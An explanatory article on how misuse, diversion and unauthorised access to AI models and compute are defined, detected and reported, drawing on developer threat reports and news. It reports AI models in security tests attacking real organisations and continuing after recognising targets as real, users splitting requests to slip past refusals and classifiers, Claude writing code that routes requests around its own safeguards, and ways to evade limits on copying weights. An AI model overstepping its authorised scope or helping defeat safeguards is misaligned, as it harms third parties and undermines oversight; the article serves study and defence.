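# Public reporting of misuse, diversion and unauthorised access to AI models and compute

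## What counts as misuse, diversion and unauthorised access

Misuse, diversion and unauthorised access are three kinds of incident in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the computing power behind it, reaches a person or is used for a purpose that its owner or the law does not allow. Someone who writes scam messages with a commercial chatbot misuses it. A trader who declares one buyer for a shipment of restricted chips and delivers them to another diverts them. Someone who breaks into a developer's systems and copies a model gains unauthorised access. Developers report some incidents voluntarily, laws in the European Union and a few American states require them to report others to officials, and journalists, prosecutors and victims reveal more. No single body receives all of these reports, and an unknown number of incidents are never reported.

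### Models, chips and the records they leave

A trained AI model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer and, with some further training, remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner has no missing files to notice. Copying weights or other data out of the system that holds them is called *exfiltration*.

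Many commercial developers keep their model weights private and sell access to a *hosted model*, which runs on the provider's machines and sends only its answers back to the user. The provider can therefore log requests, refuse some of them and close the accounts of users who break its terms. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and so give up these powers over the downloaded copies.

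Training and running a model both take *compute*, meaning chips, servers and rented cloud capacity. The most important chips are accelerators, which do many simple calculations at once. A server is a computer with several accelerators, often eight, plus memory and fast network links, and a large data centre holds thousands of servers. Firms can rent time on servers from a cloud provider instead of buying them, and the provider may own machines in one country and serve a customer in another. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of servers, but there is no shipment to inspect when a customer abroad rents them over the internet.

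All of this leaves records, but in different hands.

| Party | Records it ordinarily holds | What it ordinarily cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Accounts, payments, network addresses, requests and answers for as long as it keeps them | The people behind a reseller's account; anything done with a copy of the weights |
| Cloud provider | The customer's stated identity, bills, which machines ran and when | What the customer computed, and for whom |
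| Chip maker | Serial numbers and the first buyer, often a server builder or distributor | Later sales and the chip's present location |
| Reseller of chips or of model access | The next buyer, or the end users | What those buyers do afterwards |
| Exporter | Shipping papers, the declared destination and user, any licence | Where the goods went after delivery |
| Victim | Traces on its own machines, its losses | Who was responsible, and often whether a model played any part |

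How much data a developer holds also depends on its contracts. Some business customers want *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not store their requests and answers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had introduced a system for such customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such a system may flag a conversation but leave investigators with little record of it.

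### Two questions

Most incidents can be classified by whether the owner allowed the person to access the model, system or chips, and whether the law and the owner's terms allowed the use or destination.

*Misuse* is the use of a model or compute for a purpose that the law or the provider's terms forbid, whether or not the user has an account. In the simplest case, an authorised user does something forbidden. *Diversion* is the delivery of a model, chip or computing service to a person, place or use other than the one declared or permitted. Server smuggling is a standard example. The first sale may be lawful, but the servers then go somewhere not listed in the paperwork. *Unauthorised access* is entry to a model, its weights or a computing system without the owner's permission or beyond what the owner permitted. It counts as unauthorised access whatever the intruder does next, but an intruder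 who commits fraud through a stolen account has also committed misuse.

Permission to use a model can come from a contract or from the state, and it can end overnight. In June 2026 the Trump administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic objected that the government's concern did not warrant this, but complied by switching the models off for all its customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) dates the shutdown to Friday 12 June and describes the directive as an export control. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the network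 company Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept a preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. A request that was ordinary use on the Thursday could have put Anthropic in breach of a federal directive by the Saturday. Anthropic may have cut off all its customers because an email address and a payment card do not reveal a user's nationality.

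### Hard cases

A paying customer who uses a model to plan a crime has authorised access, but is misusing the model because of his purpose. The same holds for a customer who breaks the provider's terms by collecting a model's answers to train a rival, which is illicit distillation. The provider can't observe purpose directly, since a novelist and a burglar can ask the same question about locks. A developer's count of misuse cases is therefore a count of its own inferences about what people intended, drawn from their requests, the pattern of account activity and whatever else it knows about them.

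Unauthorised access can come through a legitimate customer's account. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic began to lock out some users after malware on their computers had stolen their login sessions. When a user logs in, the browser stores a small file, called a session cookie, that keeps the user logged in. A thief who copies the cookie can use the account without logging in or passing the two-factor check, so the provider's systems treated the thief's requests as those of a paying customer with a valid session. This was unauthorised access, whatever the thieves' purpose. Anthropic ended the sessions, removed the saved payment methods and refunded the unauthorised charges.

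A *reseller platform* passes many people's requests to a hosted model through its own accounts. If it serves users in a country that the developer's terms exclude, it is diverting the service, even though its account is valid and nobody has broken in. Those users have also reached the model without the developer's permission, though some may believe they bought a legitimate service. The developer sees one busy account. Only the platform knows who its customers are, and it has good reason not to disclose them.

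A harder case is a firm that is barred from buying certain chips and instead rents them in a third country's data centre. It imports nothing, and the cloud provider has agreed to the rental. Whether this is diversion depends on whether the export rules cover computing services as well as hardware, and on what the firm told the provider about itself. If the rules cover only shipments of goods, and the firm gave its real name and purpose, the rental is not diversion, even if it undermines the aim of the rules. If the firm rented through a shell company, the rental is diversion even though no chip moved, because the service went to someone other than the declared customer.

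Unauthorised access is generally not an issue with an openly published model, because the developer lets anyone download it, though a licence or a law may still bar particular recipients. Using such a model to commit fraud is still misuse. But users can run the model without a provider, so there is no account to close and no log to search. The evidence is on the offender's own machine and in whatever reached the victim, who usually cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

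In the last case, the intruder is an AI *agent*, a model that acts through software tools, running commands and visiting websites over many steps. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations.

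The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, the machines were in fact online. In a review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude had gone on to attack real targets:

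- In four runs the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run the model's written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, and the attack went on.
- In one run Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security firm's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that firm's infrastructure.
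- In one run an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real.

The owners of these systems had not permitted the access, so it was unauthorised. The definition does not require a human intruder or an intention to harm. Misuse is a poor fit because the testers had a legitimate purpose and, Anthropic argues, the models were doing what the exercise asked while mistaken about where they were. The incidents have victims and an operator but no offender in the usual sense, and Anthropic wrote that it was fixing the problems "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This account is Anthropic's own, though the company said it was in talks with METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, about an outside review with access to all the transcripts.

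The number of incidents then grew as the search expanded. Muncaster (2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Stan (2026) reported that the review covered 481 million transcripts and that the same outside partner had built all four tests.

### The Mythos Preview case

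Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it generally. The company said that in testing the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser and had written working attacks on them. It offered the model only to organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 other organisations. Anthropic staff had access to an early version from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

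Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made a breach public on 21 April. It reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents its reporters had seen and on one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

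Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, a forum post that reproduces much of Bloomberg's text, has the fullest account of how the group gained access. The group met in a channel on Discord, a chat service, where members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search public websites for details developers have left exposed. One person already had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that tests them. The group then guessed the new model's online address based on the format of Anthropic's addresses, which it knew from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI developers with training.

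Bloomberg reports that the contractor's existing permissions were crucial, and that the Mercor data helped the group work out where to use them. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* gives the Mercor breach too much weight by concluding that it caused the one at Anthropic. The article also traces the Mercor breach back to LiteLLM, an open-source tool through which thieves had entered the company.

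The source said the group used Mythos for tasks such as building simple websites, and avoided cybersecurity requests so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also said the members wanted to play with new models and had access to several other unreleased ones. A live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but the claim that it used the model with restraint rests only on the word of one unnamed person.

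Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and had seen no sign that the activity extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The phrase "a report" suggests that the news came from outside the company, though Anthropic did not say when it first knew.

By the definitions above, this was unauthorised access, because the contractor went beyond their permission and the other members had none. If the source is right about the websites, the group used the model harmlessly, so there was no misuse. The incident could also be called diversion, because a service meant for one vendor's evaluation work went to a group of hobbyists. That term draws attention to the vendor's possible fault, and The Next Web similarly describes the group as exploiting a gap between Anthropic's controls and those of a vendor with access. No published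 account describes exfiltration. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) uses "leaked" in the headline *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, but the reports describe people using a hosted model, which its provider can in principle cut off, unlike a copy of the weights.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes David Lindner, the security chief of a software firm, who thought the breach was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. That is a reasonable guess given the numbers. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easy this breach had been.

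On 23 April, two days after the first report, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. At about the same time, the trade site VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off the group's access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. These questions do not appear to have been answered publicly since. Anthropic did confirm a different intrusion in October 2026, also through a supplier, the maker of some of its business software. According to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026), the company said the intruder reached sales, personnel and IT systems but no weights, source code or user messages.

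### From event to publication

Five things normally have to happen before the public learns of an incident. First, the *event* occurs. *Detection* occurs when someone in a position to act notices it. *Attribution* is a finding, with a stated degree of confidence, of who was responsible. A *report* is an account given to a party with a particular claim to it, such as a regulator, the police or the victim. *Publication* makes an account available to everyone else.

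Anthropic's test incidents went through the steps in order. The earliest happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Attribution took no effort because the evidence was in its own transcripts. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The Mythos Preview case did not follow this order. Two weeks after the event, a news agency published an account from an informant, and Anthropic first commented publicly in reply to it.

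Publication can also prompt another company to look for incidents of its own. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published, and says it had not known until then that its test machines were online.

Incidents most easily go unreported when nobody detects them, and undetected incidents cannot be counted. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed that Claude had been in its systems. PyPI's automatic defences removed the malicious package, but Anthropic still had to tell the registry's staff what it had been. A misuse monitor has nothing to find when a user sticks to harmless tasks, as the Mythos group reportedly did. Misuse by staff and contractors is also hard to detect, because their activity logs consist mostly of permitted work. Delaney and colleagues warn that insiders may misuse, copy or tamper with models, and that companies use their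 most capable systems internally with little outside scrutiny.

In other incidents, it is unclear who was responsible. In the case of the stolen login sessions, Anthropic could name the malware families but referred only to a "bad actor" behind them. An organisation that finds an intruder in its systems may be unable to tell a criminal from another company's test. The test's operator can attribute the incident most easily, because it can read the whole episode in a transcript, but it also has the most to lose from doing so.

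Even a firm that knows what happened and who did it may not have to tell anyone. A legal duty to report begins only when an incident meets the condition set by law, called the *reporting trigger*, and many incidents do not. In those cases the firm decides whether to disclose. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) shows how hard it is for outsiders to learn what firms decided. Casar, a Texas Democrat, had led dozens of members of Congress in asking how often in the past year an Anthropic model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, and whether the company had told any government body, affected party or the public. In a follow-up letter, he wrote that Anthropic's reply did not address the question, and asked for the internal rules that govern when the company must report an incident to victims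 and to the government.

A report may also reach only its recipient. Anthropic emailed the owners of the hijacked accounts, and the emails became public because some recipients posted screenshots. Regulators may keep the reports they receive confidential, sometimes for good reason. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their insider safeguards to officials in a private annex, because a published version could guide a malicious employee. Anthropic promised to release the transcript of the run that produced the malicious package, but said it was withholding the others to protect the organisations that Claude had entered. Casar had asked for the logs, and called the company's response insufficient.

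## How developers find misuse of hosted models, and what their threat reports show

Every request to a hosted model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider is usually the first party able to notice misuse. The larger developers employ investigators to look for it, and some also publish *threat reports* describing misuse they found on their own services. The developer finds the case, decides who was probably behind it and chooses whether to tell the public. How reliable these reports are depends on how the developer looks for misuse and what it cannot see.

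### From a flag to a ban

Detection often starts with a *classifier*, a program trained to sort text into categories, such as ordinary chemistry questions and requests for help with explosives. The provider can run classifiers on users' requests, the model's answers, or both. The classifier gives each exchange a score, and if the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange, flags it for review, or both. A lower threshold catches more misuse but flags more innocent users. Developers also train the model to refuse some requests.

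A patient user can get past both by making each piece of the work look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to build spying software and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective once the operator split the work into small tasks and spread them over later sessions. In another case, a Russian buyer used Claude to get restricted European goods through third countries. Each request, for a price or a supplier, looked like routine purchasing work.

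Providers look at accounts as well as text. They know how a customer opened and paid for an account, when it is active and which network address it connects from. Anthropic found accounts with randomly generated email addresses, opened shortly before use, that connected through rented American servers to hide the user's country. Anthropic can require proof of identity from accounts that look suspicious, and it bans those that fail to provide it. Language can also expose a false identity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who posed as a Hong Kong consultancy. They wrote prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland but not in Hong Kong, and mostly worked mainland office hours.

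Investigators next look for other accounts run by the same people. They can group accounts that share payment details, network addresses or document templates into a *cluster*, which the provider can then close all at once. These links vary in strength. Anthropic noticed that two Chinese surveillance operations used the same exit address of a commercial VPN, a service that hides where its users connect from. Many unrelated people may share such an address, so it is weak evidence on its own. Even a correct link can lead to accounts used for lawful work. Of nine accounts that Anthropic tied to a Russian group building software for attack drones, eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

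People then read the conversations and compare them with public information. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors about their own propaganda work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told the station that this shortcut had helped get them caught.

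Some investigations start with a lead from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a network of scammers in Cambodia. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to their targets on WhatsApp and Telegram. A messaging service can detect that one account is contacting hundreds of strangers, when the AI provider may only have a record of translation requests.

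Developers finally ban the accounts and, in some cases, tell others. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but it seldom names the authorities. It describes all its cases as disrupted, which in its chapter on weapons means that it banned every account it could link to the people concerned. The harm may continue after a ban. One subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the platform, which runs on the customer's own machines with a local model.

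### Why most flags are wrong

Misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so a flag is limited evidence of misuse. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. These figures are invented and assume a generous level of accuracy, yet only about 1% of the flagged accounts would be malicious.

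| | Malicious accounts | Other accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 99,999 | 100,989 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,011 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

Of the 100,989 flagged accounts, 990 are malicious, or about 1%. Catching the remaining ten malicious accounts would barely change that share, so to raise it the provider would have to reduce false flags. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the rate assumed here.

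If the provider had to report every flag to the police, it would send about 100,000 reports on innocent people along with 990 useful ones. Reading them at half an hour each would occupy about 28 full-time officers for a year. The police would also hold private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. A provider that published its flags as "attempts at misuse" would overstate the number of malicious accounts a hundredfold.

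Further checks quickly raise the share of flagged accounts that are malicious. A second test, based on payment and location, might catch 90% of the flagged malicious accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. That would leave 891 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so nearly half of the remaining accounts would be malicious. A third test with the same error rates would leave about 802 malicious accounts and 10 innocent ones. The provider would then be flagging very few innocent accounts, but it would have missed almost 200 malicious ones.

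This calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent, but in practice they often aren't. A virologist in a country the provider does not serve may show two signs of misuse for innocent reasons: she sets off a biology classifier because of her job, and she uses a VPN because she has no other way to connect.

Heavy use causes a similar problem because classifiers often judge single exchanges, and false flags accumulate. If a classifier wrongly flags one exchange in 1,000, a customer who makes 1,000 innocent requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag. The provider needs a rule for how many flags, and of what kind, justify a closer look.

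Searching a narrower group helps because misuse may be more common there. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity that it associated with the institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were still ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm as well as benefit.

### What the provider cannot see

Zero data retention removes much of the evidence needed for these later checks, so it is hard for the provider to clear false flags or follow up on correct ones. The provider also cannot search past conversations when it learns of a new method of misuse.

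A reseller platform hides its customers from the model provider. Anthropic investigated an account that had been used to write a grant application for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox, and found that it relayed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. They had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one had used Claude Opus 5 to draft the whole application in about an hour. The provider cannot tell from such an account's overall activity what any one customer is doing, and banning the account cuts off all of them.

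Stolen credentials lead investigators to the victim instead. Anthropic believes that affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, took AI access keys from the software suppliers of a company they had broken into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

When someone uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the activity. According to Anthropic, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the supposed singles. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and a third model edited pictures. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed that the apps sold customers machine-written romance as human. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 real people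 talked to the apps' 4,700 invented singles.

A user who is refused may also just take the work elsewhere. OpenAI reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and that the model refused. The campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT, which OpenAI learned only because the same user later asked the model to edit status reports about it.

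### The chikungunya case

Anthropic wrote in its September report that its biology classifier had blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the chikungunya virus, which spreads through mosquitoes and causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Scientists also do such work to develop vaccines. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic investigated further because the application presented the researchers as civilians, while the work was to take place at a military institute.

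Anthropic found a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions, in countries where the company does not offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through American servers to avoid the regional block and used a zero-data-retention service, which hid the content of the scientists' requests. But the platform's developers programmed with Claude through grey-market resellers and fake accounts without this protection, which is probably how Anthropic learned so much about them. They had noticed that Claude's refusals bothered their academic customers, so they built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model.

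Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Its customers still reached Claude through partners with zero-data-retention service. The developer also changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a prohibited question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had presented as a fix for needless refusals.

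The virus research also continued, and Claude gave editorial help with its results. The researchers now described their changes as removing functions from the virus, whereas the aim in the grant application had been to strengthen it. Anthropic concluded that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. In September, Anthropic was still banning accounts it linked to the platform.

The platform was diverting the service. It is harder to judge whether the scientists misused the model in a more serious sense. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and it names neither the institute nor the country, so no outside virologist can assess the project. Anthropic is the only source for the account of the platform, but the account is plausible, partly because it reflects badly on the company. A ban it had described as a disruption worked for only a few days, and its own model helped write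 the workaround.

### Anthropic's report of September 2026

The chikungunya case is one of five biology cases in the report, which Anthropic published on 10 September 2026. The report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and follows threat reports from March, August and November 2025. Anthropic sorts the cases into seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, scams and fraud, and illicit distillation. The distillation cases include accusations against Chinese rivals.

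The contents list in the printed version of Anthropic's report gives influence operations 40 pages, cyber operations 37 and scams four. These page counts do not show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic writes that the cases are not typical, and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Its investigators also look for such cases. Its August report (Anthropic, 2025) described a dedicated team that investigates sophisticated real-world cases in depth, so even a large number of simple scams might get no space.

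For each case, Anthropic describes what the users asked for, where Claude refused and where it complied, and sometimes how sure the investigators are about who was responsible. In the cyber and scam cases, it also lists technical traces, such as web addresses and names of malicious software, so that other companies can search for them. It privately sent Apple and Google details of how the dating apps had evaded app-store review.

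Anthropic withheld the most detail in the biology chapter. It left out the names of the research institutions, the countries, and the specific agents and techniques, although it did name chikungunya. It reasons that the people involved are working scientists and that publicity could endanger them. In one of these cases, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged that Claude had given mostly clerical help, but readers can't check that judgement without seeing the conversations.

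Bans are also a poor guide to the kind of harm involved. Two other biology cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the classifier was designed to let almost all of this work through because the same research can lead to medicines. Anthropic banned the accounts because the users were in countries it does not serve, so a count of bans by rule broken would put these cases under geography.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

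OpenAI began its series of threat reports in February 2024. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), published that October, reported more than 20 operations and deceptive networks disrupted since January. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in June, presented ten cases, and the October 2025 edition gave a running total of over 40 networks. OpenAI counts networks, each of which may be a handful of accounts or a large organisation, and investigators can split or merge them as they learn more.

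The February 2026 report has seven case studies on scams, influence operations and the targeting of Americans by people probably in China. Since then OpenAI has switched to shorter reports on one or two cases. These include a June report on two Chinese influence campaigns, the July report on scammers in Cambodia, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August. Shorter reports can appear soon after an investigation ends, but they make it harder to see whether a kind of misuse is growing.

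OpenAI makes more effort to describe real-world results than Anthropic does in its biology chapter. It rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which researchers devised to measure how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. In its June report, OpenAI gave the lowest rating, Category One, to a Chinese campaign that targeted OpenAI's reputation. In October, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, a Russian campaign in Latin America was the first that OpenAI placed in Category Five, the second-highest rating. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts the campaign used.

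Google works from a wider set of evidence. In enikos.gr's *Google* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says the group's cases come from Google's Gemini model, other monitoring and the work of Mandiant, Google's security firm, which investigates break-ins for clients. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. Google released editions on 8 September and 16 November 2026, the second covering the third quarter, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026).

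Google can also see attacks that did not use its own models, because someone who breaks into a company may leave files behind, and Mandiant can examine them even if the AI provider kept no record. In the November edition, Google's analysts describe an exposed server with software that used several AI models to find and exploit flaws without human help, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. They also describe a trade in unauthorised access to powerful models through underground proxy services, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

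| Series | Main evidence | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threat reports | Conversations and account data from Claude | Selected cases, with the number of accounts in some |
| OpenAI's threat reports | Conversations and account data from ChatGPT, plus posts and websites found in public | Selected networks, with running totals in some editions |
| Google's AI Threat Tracker | Gemini, Mandiant's investigations and other monitoring | Attack methods and groups, whichever model they used |

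Other developers publish much less. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, does not appear to publish a comparable series, and neither do the French developer Mistral or the large Chinese developers, though any of them may tell officials about cases in private. One account of Chinese police work on DeepSeek's service came from Anthropic, which alleges that DeepSeek had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. Developers that publish their weights can report only on the services they host. When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it found little misuse, did not look, or chose not to disclose what it found.

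### How much weight the reports can bear

A good threat report can establish that a kind of misuse has happened, and how. Other sources can partly confirm some cases. The Russian campaign's operators claimed in their internal reports to have tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist leader. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event had taken place, according to KJZZ, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then reacted to news of it. The FBI issued a public warning about a scam described in OpenAI's February report, in which fraudsters posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money. Checks like these confirm the scheme, but the evidence of AI's role in it usually comes from the developer's records.

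The users' own words are weaker evidence. Many estimates of harm rely on what scammers and propagandists typed into the model, and OpenAI repeatedly warns that it cannot verify these claims. These users have reasons to lie to their employers as well as to their victims. According to CNA, the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find events in Latin America that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. Their memos therefore make the campaign look more effective than it was.

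Cases selected for a report can't show how common each kind of misuse is overall. Anthropic writes that in most of its cyber cases AI carried out or coordinated the attack rather than only answering questions. That may be true of the cases in the report, but the company chose them for being notable, and an attack run largely by AI is more notable than a criminal asking for help with an email. The share among all attackers who use Claude could be much lower.

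Larger counts are only slightly more informative. In a separate study of attack techniques, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which its automated safeguards and investigators had found together. The count would be more useful alongside the total number of accounts, the number that Anthropic flagged and cleared, and the hours its staff spent looking. If the company doubled its team and banned twice as many accounts the next year, the rise might reflect the extra staff rather than more misuse. Similarly, a developer that reports 50 networks may have a worse problem than one that reports ten, or it may just have better investigators.

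The developers also have a stake in the conclusions. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and a related network that claimed ChatGPT's user data had leaked, which OpenAI calls entirely false. OpenAI needs data centres and has a reputation to defend. It says the posts drew little or no attention, yet it published a report on them, in which it also calls AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership. OpenAI acknowledges that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns, but readers could still conclude that complaints about data centres are foreign propaganda, which the evidence does not support.

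Google presented its November findings alongside a new security product that it says will counter such attacks, according to Khaama Press. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that developers should offer the most powerful biological abilities only to trusted users, and noted that almost none of the misuse involved its newest and most closely guarded models. These arguments may be right, but they also suit Anthropic, which sells those models. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions.

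Anthropic's admissions of failure are stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures. It reports that Claude helped a Chinese surveillance operation across many sessions without any safeguard intervening, and that in the dating apps the model stayed in character with users who disclosed serious illness. But Anthropic chose which failures to describe, so its admissions cannot show how often its safeguards fail.

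In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they posed as attackers planning either a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. The tests triggered safeguards on all four services, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators still got usable information from each in under 12 hours. They also drew on outside sources and their own experience to complete their plans.

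The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results did not support comparisons between companies. It also did not name the platforms in its detailed findings. But its testers knew for certain which accounts were malicious, a certainty that developers can't get from their own logs. With enough such accounts, an auditor could estimate the share that a provider misses, at least for the kinds of attack the auditor tried.

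## How a copied model is recognised

A stock count can reveal that a server has been stolen but not that a model's weights have been copied, because the original files stay in place. Checking a weight file's *checksum*, a short code calculated from its contents, against the one recorded after training does not reveal copying either, because copying leaves the file unchanged. The developer may sell the model for years without learning that someone else is running it, and a legal duty to report stolen weights does not help if the developer does not know about the theft.

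A rival can also get much of a model's ability without its weights, by training another model on its answers. Collecting enough answers can take millions of requests, all of which pass through the provider's service. Copying the weights may take a single transfer, which at best leaves a trace in the logs of the owner's storage and network, so the provider has a better chance of noticing imitation while it is happening. Afterwards, copied weights are easier to recognise because they are identical to the original's, while an imitation is a new model with different weights that only approximates the original.

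### Outgoing traffic and access logs

The size of a large model gives its owner some protection. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second can move it in about 13 minutes, so someone who reads the network logs the next morning is too late to stop the theft. But if the machines that hold the weights can send out only 1 gigabyte a day, the theft takes 1,000 days, and the model would probably be out of date before the thief had all of it. Anthropic announced early limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

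A cap on outgoing data is practical because a hosted model's legitimate output is small. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes, so 10 million answers a day total about 30 gigabytes. But a thief who could disguise weights as answers would need only a thirtieth of that traffic to move 1 gigabyte a day. A service that gives a billion answers a day sends out 3 terabytes, three times the size of a 1-terabyte model, so its owner has to check where the data is going as well as how much is sent.

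A thief can also get around a cap by *quantising* the weights, which means storing each one less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the file shrinks to 500 gigabytes, usually with a modest loss of quality. Developers also copy weights between data centres and to cloud partners for legitimate reasons, and a thief can more easily hide an extra copy among these transfers. Someone inside the building may not need the network, since a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

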